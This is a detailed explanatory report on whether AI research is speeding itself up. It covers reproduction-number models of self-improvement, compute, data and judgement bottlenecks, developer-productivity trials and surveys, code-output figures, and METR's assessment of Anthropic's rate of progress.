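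The theorem doesn't refute Cunningham and colleagues either, since their 15% threshold marks the point where growth starts to feed itself, which requires much less than growth becoming infinite. But the theorem does limit what crossing that threshold would show. Ord points out that returns over any finite period can't show whether growth will eventually reach a singularity, because later gains can make up for weak early ones and later difficulties can cancel strong ones. An elasticity above 1 is evidence that progress is accelerating now, but it doesn't show how long the acceleration will last.

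Whether progress seems to speed up also depends on the measure, since the same progress can look exponential on one scale and linear on another. Some measures could even go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, would become infinite if a model completed every task of the kind METR tests. That model could still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

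### A reproduction number for improvements

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a closely related threshold in a form that takes account of delays. It resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the average number of people that each infected person goes on to infect:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a is how much a small gain in capability could raise research productivity, and χ (chi) is the share of that benefit that remains after review, testing and deployment. The term σ (sigma) is how much productivity falls because the same gain has made further research harder. The effect of an improvement grows from one generation to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

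Suppose a gain in capability could raise research productivity by 30%, the developer realizes 60% of that benefit, and research becomes 20% less productive as the easier ideas run out. R is then 0.6 × 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 0.9. If the developer gets better at testing and using its agents' output, and so realizes 80% of the benefit, R rises to 1.2 and crosses the threshold, even though the model is no more capable than before.

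Fast progress doesn't show that R is above 1. In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up research without changing R. R can also pass 1 while the acceleration is still too small to notice. However much research a developer does, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most a factor of R in one generation time, which is how long it takes to go round the loop. With an R of 1.2 and a generation time of six months, the effect grows by at most 20% every six months.

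Developers can also cross the threshold together even if none would cross it alone. If two labs each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and another 0.4 from what they learn from each other, the pair has an R of 1.1. R can fall again if research becomes harder or if χ drops. χ may drop when agents produce more ideas and code than people can review or the available chips can test.

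## Limits on the loop: compute, data, human judgement and hard-to-check tasks

A laboratory with unlimited AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas and data to train the resulting models. If either ran short, more researchers would achieve little. Economists call two inputs complements when more of one is of little use without more of the other, and substitutes when one can replace the other. Most arguments about limits on the flywheel are about which inputs to AI research are complements.

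### Computing power for experiments

Developers spend far more compute on experiments than on training the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on cloud computing for research and development, and another $1.8 billion on running finished models. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5 (Denain and Wu, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, 2026). The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

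These figures are rough. They come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter's figures are projections, and Epoch had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs over. But two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026 show a similar pattern. Final training runs took 22.6% of research and development compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

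This shows that developers value experiments, but not whether better researchers could manage with fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out by estimating the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. The two are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Suppose a developer multiplies its research workforce by 100 but adds no chips, and both inputs start with equal weight. If the elasticity is 2, research effort rises 30-fold. If it is 0.5, research effort almost doubles, and adding even more researchers could never take it past double.

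Whitfill and Wu inferred the elasticity from companies' past choices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so if it can easily replace people, companies should have used far more of it per employee. Their data covers 27 company-years at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and includes wages, staff numbers, compute and its price. Compute per employee rose by about 2.6% for every 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute. This implies an elasticity of 2.58, which would let automated researchers make up for a shortage of chips.

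A second version of their model gives the opposite answer. It counts experiments instead of raw compute and assumes that developers need to test ideas at close to the size of their newest models. Those models have grown so quickly that the cost of such an experiment has risen faster than wages. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. A software-only explosion would then happen only if further improvements got easier to find as algorithms improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

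The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The estimates would still hold if the true fraction was different but constant, but both could be wrong if it changed over time. The second is especially vulnerable because the assumption amounts to holding the number of frontier experiments constant. The first is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements.

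Better researchers might also get more out of each experiment. If a developer can reliably predict a method's performance in its largest model from runs a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as fixed, but if AI became better at it than people, compute would limit research less.

Developers could provide better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no clear bottleneck at the company, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

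### Improvements that pay off only at scale

Small experiments are less useful if the best ideas work only in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in its attempt to explain an earlier estimate that language models' algorithmic efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

Researchers removed or replaced one improvement at a time in a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements made less than a twofold difference. Together, they made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the type of network that was standard before the transformers used in today's language models. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and mixture-of-experts designs brought the total to about 76-fold,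 still 290 times smaller than the gain they were trying to explain.

The researchers found much of the missing progress when they compared models of different sizes. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Extrapolated to 2023 training runs of about 10²² operations, it is roughly 350 times as efficient. A better rule for balancing model size against data, which also matters more in large runs, multiplies efficiency by another 3.7. These two changes account for about ten of the nearly twelve doublings in efficiency that the researchers could explain.

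On this account, much of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas came from growth in compute, which made two older ideas more valuable every year. If developers trained the same mixture-of-experts transformer each year with more compute, its efficiency would appear to rise by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer.

This matters for the growth condition, which uses past efficiency gains to predict what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips. If many of those gains came from making training runs larger, those gains would stop when the runs stopped growing. Developers with little spare compute might also miss valuable methods that look useless in small tests.

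However, the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the 350-fold figure is a long extrapolation. The figure also depends on how well the researchers tuned the LSTM. The study stops at 2023 and leaves out reasoning models, which by another estimate brought a gain equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute.

People who expect acceleration have taken the problem seriously. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers whether algorithms would improve half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve estimates of λ/β, the ratio that must exceed 1 for progress to speed up. Eth and Davidson's range of 0.5 to 2 would become 0.25 to 1, so no value in it would exceed 1.

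In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) concludes that growth in training compute probably contributes little to measured algorithmic progress, because AI companies are likely to measure that progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time. But Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data.

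Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest that larger training runs have not been the main source of progress. Jared Kaplan, the company's co-founder and chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

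Kaplan's statement is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' results. A run approaching 10²⁶ operations is thousands of times larger than the runs to which they extrapolated, so Anthropic can already use methods that work only at scale. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If developers can improve their models without much larger final runs, the most important shortage is of compute for experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates do not settle what effect that shortage has.

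### Better algorithms or better data

Some of what researchers count as algorithmic progress may come from better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge compares Llama 2, which learned mostly from random web pages, with Qwen3, which also learned from vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. The newer data prepared Qwen3 for the benchmarks. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. Epoch AI also thinks that better data might explain most of the measured progress in software.

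Gundlach and colleagues found less support for this. One recent dataset gives a tenfold gain in efficiency, according to its creators, but most older web datasets in the same comparison were within a factor of three of one another. The two views may be compatible because Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict text, whereas Millidge is concerned with benchmark scores, which developers can raise by adding data on the skills the benchmarks test.

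If better data has driven progress, the loop's strength depends on how developers obtain that data. Agents can help filter existing data, but filtering can only select the best of what people have already produced. Developers therefore also pay experts to create new examples. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models, according to Forethought. Once models surpass the experts, the experts will have less to teach them, and models will have to produce training data better than anything people have made.

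Forethought expects this to slow progress but not prevent acceleration, because it would make every later step harder by about the same proportion. In the earlier example, successive doublings took 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. If each took 50% longer, they would take 3, 2.25 and about 1.7 months, and each would still take three quarters as long as the one before.

Forethought also describes a "paradigm tax". Models learned today's methods from millions of tutorials, forum answers and pieces of code. When a model invents a new method, no such material exists for it, so the model's successors may understand the method less well than people understood the old ones. Models can write such material themselves, but that takes time and compute. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

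The argument works only if the handicap stays about the same. If good training data becomes harder to make with every generation, each doubling could take longer than the last. Forethought also accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay full automation of AI research, since developers have plenty of code but few records of good research judgement. That delay could matter more for an AGI forecast than the speed of progress afterwards.

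### Judgement and coordination

In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that models will acquire that judgement easily. He argues that agents do well at improving a single number, such as a model's loss, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. In the training that comes after a model learns to predict text, he attributes over 90% of the difficulty to gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other skills.

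Lambert writes that recursive self-improvement requires models to keep improving themselves, each improvement to be larger than the last, and the process to lose no efficiency. Lambert expects models to become central to AI development, but also expects friction to undermine all three conditions. Adding agents and compute, for example, would produce more and more repetition. As a result, Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

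Jones's equation already accounts for repetition through λ, so repetition alone doesn't rule out acceleration. Lambert also appeals to the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that progress in understanding intelligence makes further progress harder. The evidence Lambert quotes is that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900, which is a weak guide to research by AI.

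By Amdahl's law, the tasks that only people can do limit how much AI can speed up research, but better AI may leave fewer of these tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models technological progress as both increasing the research that each unit of compute can do and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share falls from 20% to 10%, the maximum speed-up rises from fivefold to tenfold.

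There is some reason to expect the share to fall. Forethought points out that developers have complete access to the work they want to automate, so they can see where agents fail and design training to correct it. In Anthropic's test of research decisions, models' suggestions improved within five months. Research can also speed up while people are still needed. Forethought guesses that when AI alone can do as much research as people alone, the two together could do perhaps ten times as much as either alone, because they have different strengths.

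In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical about the strength of the whole loop. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself but estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing.

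Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that the loop would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger, although Naam's chart draws on the same model. Different estimates of uplift could explain a gap of this size. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that productivity rose fourfold over 16 points on the capabilities index. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research puts the true gain at around 1.6-fold. Each point would then have added about 3% to productivity, and the loop would have to be about five times stronger.

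Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that this estimate could be wrong too. Those who expect acceleration could also argue that the latest models help much more than the average over those 16 points suggests.

Developers may also slow the loop on purpose. Kaplan writes that they must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Laboratories would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. If they kept to these limits, human review would remain a bottleneck even after models no longer needed it.

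### Acceleration in tasks that are easy to check

Even if AI research speeds up, models may not improve as quickly at other work. Most other work requires broad capabilities, but the research loop can run on narrow ones alone, such as speeding up training code, where a computer can check the results.

Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they improve with each gain in efficiency. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency raises a model's broad capabilities by 20%, the second by 10%, the third by 5%, and so on. Even if the doublings keep coming faster, the total improvement will stay below 50%.

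Cunningham and colleagues find a split like this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. The fast-moving area could still include much of mathematics and programming, and progress there could eventually spread to other work. Until then, models could be far better than any person at some tasks and still fall short of AGI. Rapid progress in mathematics and code should therefore change a forecast of AGI less than equally rapid progress across all kinds of work would.

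Skills involving images, video and the physical world are only partly easy to check. In a simulator, a program can tell whether a robot has put a block in a bowl, and an agent can practise all night, as Nvidia's did. With a real robot, each attempt takes as long as the arm needs to move, and somebody may have to put the pieces back. If the simulator models friction or contact incorrectly, the agent may learn movements that fail on a real robot.

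Video prediction is also easy to grade, but a model may score higher only because it predicts textures better. If AI progress accelerated because results were easy to check, the acceleration would therefore probably reach code before physical skills, and simulated tasks before real ones.

Forethought expects the gap to close quickly, because a method of learning can work in new areas even when a trained model can't. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero learning algorithm can master both games. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it now works for images, sound and robot control. AI researchers working only inside a data centre might therefore discover a method that learns from as few examples as a person needs.

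Developers would then have to collect those examples. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head-mounted cameras for four months, they would provide about 300 years of experience per job. It guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

In this scenario, the flywheel makes multimodal training more useful because progress in AI research comes first and allows models to learn jobs from relatively little video. The multimodal claim instead rests on the hope that large amounts of video will lead to general intelligence. But the scenario depends on a learning method that doesn't yet exist. Forethought is unsure whether models trained from scratch will ever learn from as few examples as people do, and says it is unclear how much language models have improved at this. Companies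 might also refuse to share recordings of their work for fear of helping competitors.

### From revenue to chips

Money could loosen several of these limits, since it pays for chips, experts and data. According to Todd, the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing eightfold a year.

Some of that acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of total revenue, because its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Anthropic's own growth also sped up. Its revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 81-fold. Todd thought this was unlikely to last because there was not enough compute.

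Developers have been spending much more on compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 total.

Spending more doesn't buy proportionally more compute if the price of compute rises. That price had been falling by around 30% a year, but Todd reports that it rose by 30% in four months as demand for AI grew. If AI could do everything a remote worker does, Todd thinks the cost of renting an Nvidia H100 chip could climb from about $2 an hour towards $50, a typical white-collar wage. High prices encourage companies to build more data centres, but until those open, each chip a laboratory keeps for research costs it more in lost revenue.

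Construction is a slower constraint. Most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI, so the leading developers can expand for a while by taking a larger share. After that, the total has to grow faster, and companies' capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Even if the price of compute fell by 30% a year again, companies would have to about double their spending every year to triple the amount of compute they buy every year. After two years, they would be spending more than $4 trillion a year.

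The laboratories can't pay for growth on that scale out of current revenue. Cunningham and colleagues point out that outside investment already finances much of the laboratories' spending. So the money loop depends on what investors expect future models to earn, and investors can lose confidence even while models are improving.

The Nasdaq Composite fell by 5.5% on 5 November 2026, according to The Next Web. An index of chip companies' shares fell by a quarter over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres.

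Lower share prices make it more expensive for companies to raise money, which could delay or cancel data centres due to open in later years. They don't affect chips already running or reduce what customers pay for AI. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, a shortage of chips in those later years would also make AI researchers less useful, because they could run fewer experiments.

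## How much AI speeds up the people who build it

The weakest number in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation is how much more research people get done as models improve. The closest measurements are of uplift, which is how many times more work someone does with AI than without it. Estimates of uplift for technical staff in 2026 range from about 1.4 to 4. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the author expects AI that can take over a laboratory's coding in about four years, but would shorten that to 1.3 years if the highest estimate were confirmed.

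It is hard to measure how much AI speeds people up because nobody can observe how the same month would have gone without it. People misjudge their own speed, and AI changes what they choose to do. A researcher may build an interactive chart in an hour with AI when it would otherwise have taken a week, but that doesn't mean AI has saved a week of useful work, because without AI the researcher would never have built the chart. Counting code doesn't solve the problem either, since people write more code when it takes less effort.

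### A slowdown in early 2025

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes one that METR ran with 16 developers, who worked on large, mature projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. Because they had defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't switch to work that suited AI better.

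The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts had predicted larger cuts, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

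Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the model, checking its output and doing nothing visible. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well, where it could help less. Becker and colleagues noted that AI might still speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code.

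The models in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is no guide to how AI affects developers now. The gap between the developers' beliefs and the measured result is more lasting evidence. After many hours of using AI, they misjudged its effect by about 40 percentage points, believing it had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, working about 1.2 times as fast, and the new recruits took 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits, so both results are consistent with no effect.

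METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, although METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the developers and tasks that AI would have sped up the most.

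Agents also made the work harder to time. A developer who worked on something else while an agent did a task might be unable to say how long the task had taken.

These problems will get worse as AI becomes more useful, since fewer people will agree to work without it. Their reluctance suggests they find AI valuable, but it doesn't show how much faster AI makes them. In the first trial, some developers said the work took less effort with AI, even though they were slower on average.

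### What people report about their own work

Without a reliable trial, researchers have had to rely more on surveys. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but the medians for three questions about value were between 1.4x and 2x.

METR gives an example of how AI can increase the speed of work much more than its value. Suppose an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would otherwise have taken 30 times as long. That week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, which looks like a 3.9-fold gain in speed. But if the website adds little to the academic's research, the gain in value is tiny.

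For the flywheel, the change in uplift over time matters as much as its level. On one of the value questions, the median respondent put uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. If those answers are right, better models and more practice with them made people about 1.5 times as productive in March 2026 as they had been a year earlier. But respondents were recalling the 2025 figure and guessing the 2027 one.

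These answers may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could find public work from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of recipients replied to METR's emails, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

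Records of what people did with AI have some of the same weaknesses. METR (2026) used transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven technical staff to estimate how much time AI had saved on each task. The savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, but only for tasks the staff chose to do with AI. METR treats the figures as a soft upper limit on the gain in productivity.

The best-known estimate from inside an AI lab is higher than the survey's. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. The question was about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the low-value work they took on because of AI. Anthropic said the true uplift was probably somewhat lower, partly because of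 METR's findings about self-reports.

It is also unclear what respondents meant by "four times". Under Redwood Research's demanding definition, a fourfold speedup means Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and giving them up to have all its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings. Redwood's author, an outsider, guesses with low confidence that the speedup by that standard was only about 1.55 times. The definition is still useful because it counts the whole job.

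The wording of a survey can also push answers down. Anthropic relied mainly on an earlier survey of 16 staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate AI research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises this reliance. The survey's crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "<50% chance", so someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero.

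In the survey's introduction, Anthropic also told staff that it would use their answers to help rule out a dangerous level of capability. Five people initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up with those five but not the others. It then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

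### When one part of a job becomes ten times faster

By Amdahl's law, making half of a job ten times faster raises output only about 1.8-fold, and the gain is smaller if the faster half adds work to the other half. A researcher might spend 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, six hours reviewing and testing it, and 14 hours choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI cuts the coding to two hours, reviewing and testing might grow to 12 hours, because the researcher didn't write the new code and has to check it more carefully.

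| Part of the week | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 20 | 2 |
| Reviewing and testing | 6 | 12 |
| Everything else | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 40 | 28 |

The same work now takes 28 hours, so the researcher is about 1.4 times as fast. If AI wrote the code instantly, the work would still take 26 hours, a speed-up of about 1.5 times. Halving the review time would save six hours instead of two.

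This calculation assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work. In practice, people do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. They might run an analysis in five ways instead of one, or take on projects that need a lot of code and little discussion. Some of that extra work is valuable, so the true uplift can be higher than the figure calculated for a fixed week.

### Eight times as much code

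Anthropic's engineers now merge eight times as much code as before, which shows this change in behaviour. If coding had been half their job, and every project still needed the same mix of code and other work, they could at most have doubled their output of code, however fast the coding became.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a standard economic model to estimate the uplift behind the eightfold rise:

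uplift = M^β

Here M is how many times as much code people produce with AI, and β is the share of their time they spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is 0.5, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Uplift is much less than 8 because other inputs, such as good ideas about what to test, haven't increased, so each extra piece of code adds less than the last.

The formula assumes a particular degree of substitution between code and other work, but Kwa finds that the uplift hardly depends on it. If extra code is a poor substitute, researchers would move time away from coding, so coding must have become about 23 times faster for the amount of code to rise eightfold. If it is a good substitute, they would spend more time coding, and coding need only have become about five times faster. The uplift is between 2.75 and 2.91 in either case, because where the speedup is larger, the extra code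 is less useful.

The model's weak point is that it counts a line of code written in 2026 as worth the same as a line written before AI, although AI models often use more lines to do the same thing. Using data from the 2025 trial, Kwa estimates that developers wrote about 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI, but the data come from only ten people and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. If 1.8 is right, the eightfold rise is equivalent to a rise of about 4.4-fold. Uplift falls to around 2 after allowing for AI helping less with the most important code.

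Kwa's own central estimate is 2.5. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, thinks this puts too much weight on one measure. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and about half of it is worth very little, the real increase in code output is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6, almost the same as Redwood's guess. But Kwa also assumes that AI speeds up only coding. If it also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the original 2.8 would become 3.2.

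Anthropic could settle much of this disagreement by measuring how much of its new code anyone uses and how its researchers now divide their time. The eightfold figure alone is compatible with an uplift of either 1.6x or 3x.

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

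AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. They estimated that AI use at April 2026 levels raised output 1.46-fold. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, so it could have come from better models and automated reviewers, or from something unrelated to AI. AI therefore probably multiplied the company's output by between about 1.5 and 2.1.

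The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The gain started at about 12% when a developer first used AI and grew with use. Heavy users produced about three times as much as before, while light users gained nothing. People with more to do may also use AI more, which could explain part of this difference.

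Adopting AI also raised output more in newer projects, by 44% in those started since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones. The 12% gain could have been due to chance. This pattern fits the 2025 trial, in which developers worked on old, complex projects. It also suggests that a laboratory might gain more from AI in new research code than in the large systems it uses to train its models.

He and colleagues found no sign that AI users pulled further ahead of non-users after the release of a better model. The flywheel argument depends on such a widening gap, but the test was weak because only 36 developers were still working without AI by the end, and new models could have helped them indirectly.

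Most of the extra work fell on reviewers. The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each had twice as much to review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers filled the gap. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring about obvious faults but is weak evidence of whether the code will be hard to maintain.

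The company gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects, so He and colleagues think the gain is closer to an upper limit than to the industry average. Conditions at AI laboratories are at least as favourable, because they have earlier access to better models.

### Written code and released software

A pull request is only a step towards software people can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how far the gains carried through to finished software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

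| What they counted | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A developer who wrote 17 times as much code released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps that still need people, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows it is 0.25, which makes the two strong complements. If both started with equal weight and people did no more work than before, unlimited code would raise the output of a stage by only about 26%.

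The number of new apps rose in three of four large online stores, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the stores. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

An elasticity as low as 0.25 is hard to reconcile with Kwa's model. Even at 0.3, coding at Anthropic would have had to become 114 times faster to produce eight times as much code, which Kwa considers implausible. One explanation is that laboratories can turn extra code into results more easily than open-source developers can. A researcher can run an experiment once, learn from it and delete the code without preparing a release. The other explanation is that much of Anthropic's extra code adds little, as Rush suspects.

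Measuring productivity at the early steps can be misleading. The same tools made the same developers 17 times or 1.3 times as productive, depending on the step measured. The 30% increase is not an estimate of uplift at an AI laboratory, because neither releases nor app downloads measure research progress.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even a correct figure for uplift overstates how much faster AI itself improves, because research also needs compute. Redwood Research assumes that the pace of algorithmic research is proportional to

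(speed of staff)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

It also assumes that better algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest. The next table applies these assumptions to three estimates of uplift, with compute held fixed.

| Estimate of uplift | Pace of algorithmic research | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood) | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 2.5 (Kwa) | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
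| 4 (Anthropic's poll) | 2.1 times | 1.8 times |

The exponents are guesses. Redwood considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for staff, so the result of a fourfold uplift could be anywhere between 1.3 and 2.1. The split between algorithms and training runs is also uncertain. If algorithms have dominated recent progress, as Kaplan says, the last column should be closer to the middle one.

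Anthropic expects uplift to speed up AI progress much less than Redwood does. When it announced the fourfold figure, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would take around 40-fold uplift, roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood puts the requirement at about fivefold. Under Redwood's other assumptions, Anthropic's figure implies an exponent for staff of about 0.25, so making every researcher twice as fast would speed up algorithmic research by only 19%. That could be right if experiments are short of compute, but Anthropic had not published the model behind its estimate, and Redwood suspected that the survey's "4x" did not measure uplift in any precise sense.

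## Whether AI capabilities are now improving faster

An evaluator can measure how quickly models are improving instead of estimating how productive the researchers building them have become. Capability acceleration is the current rate of improvement divided by an earlier rate. Calculating it doesn't require estimating how much progress researchers would have made without AI over the same period, but explaining what caused the change does.

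METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed attempt to determine whether AI capabilities are now improving faster. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's project at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR worked from records of how Anthropic's unreleased models had scored and did not ask to try the models.

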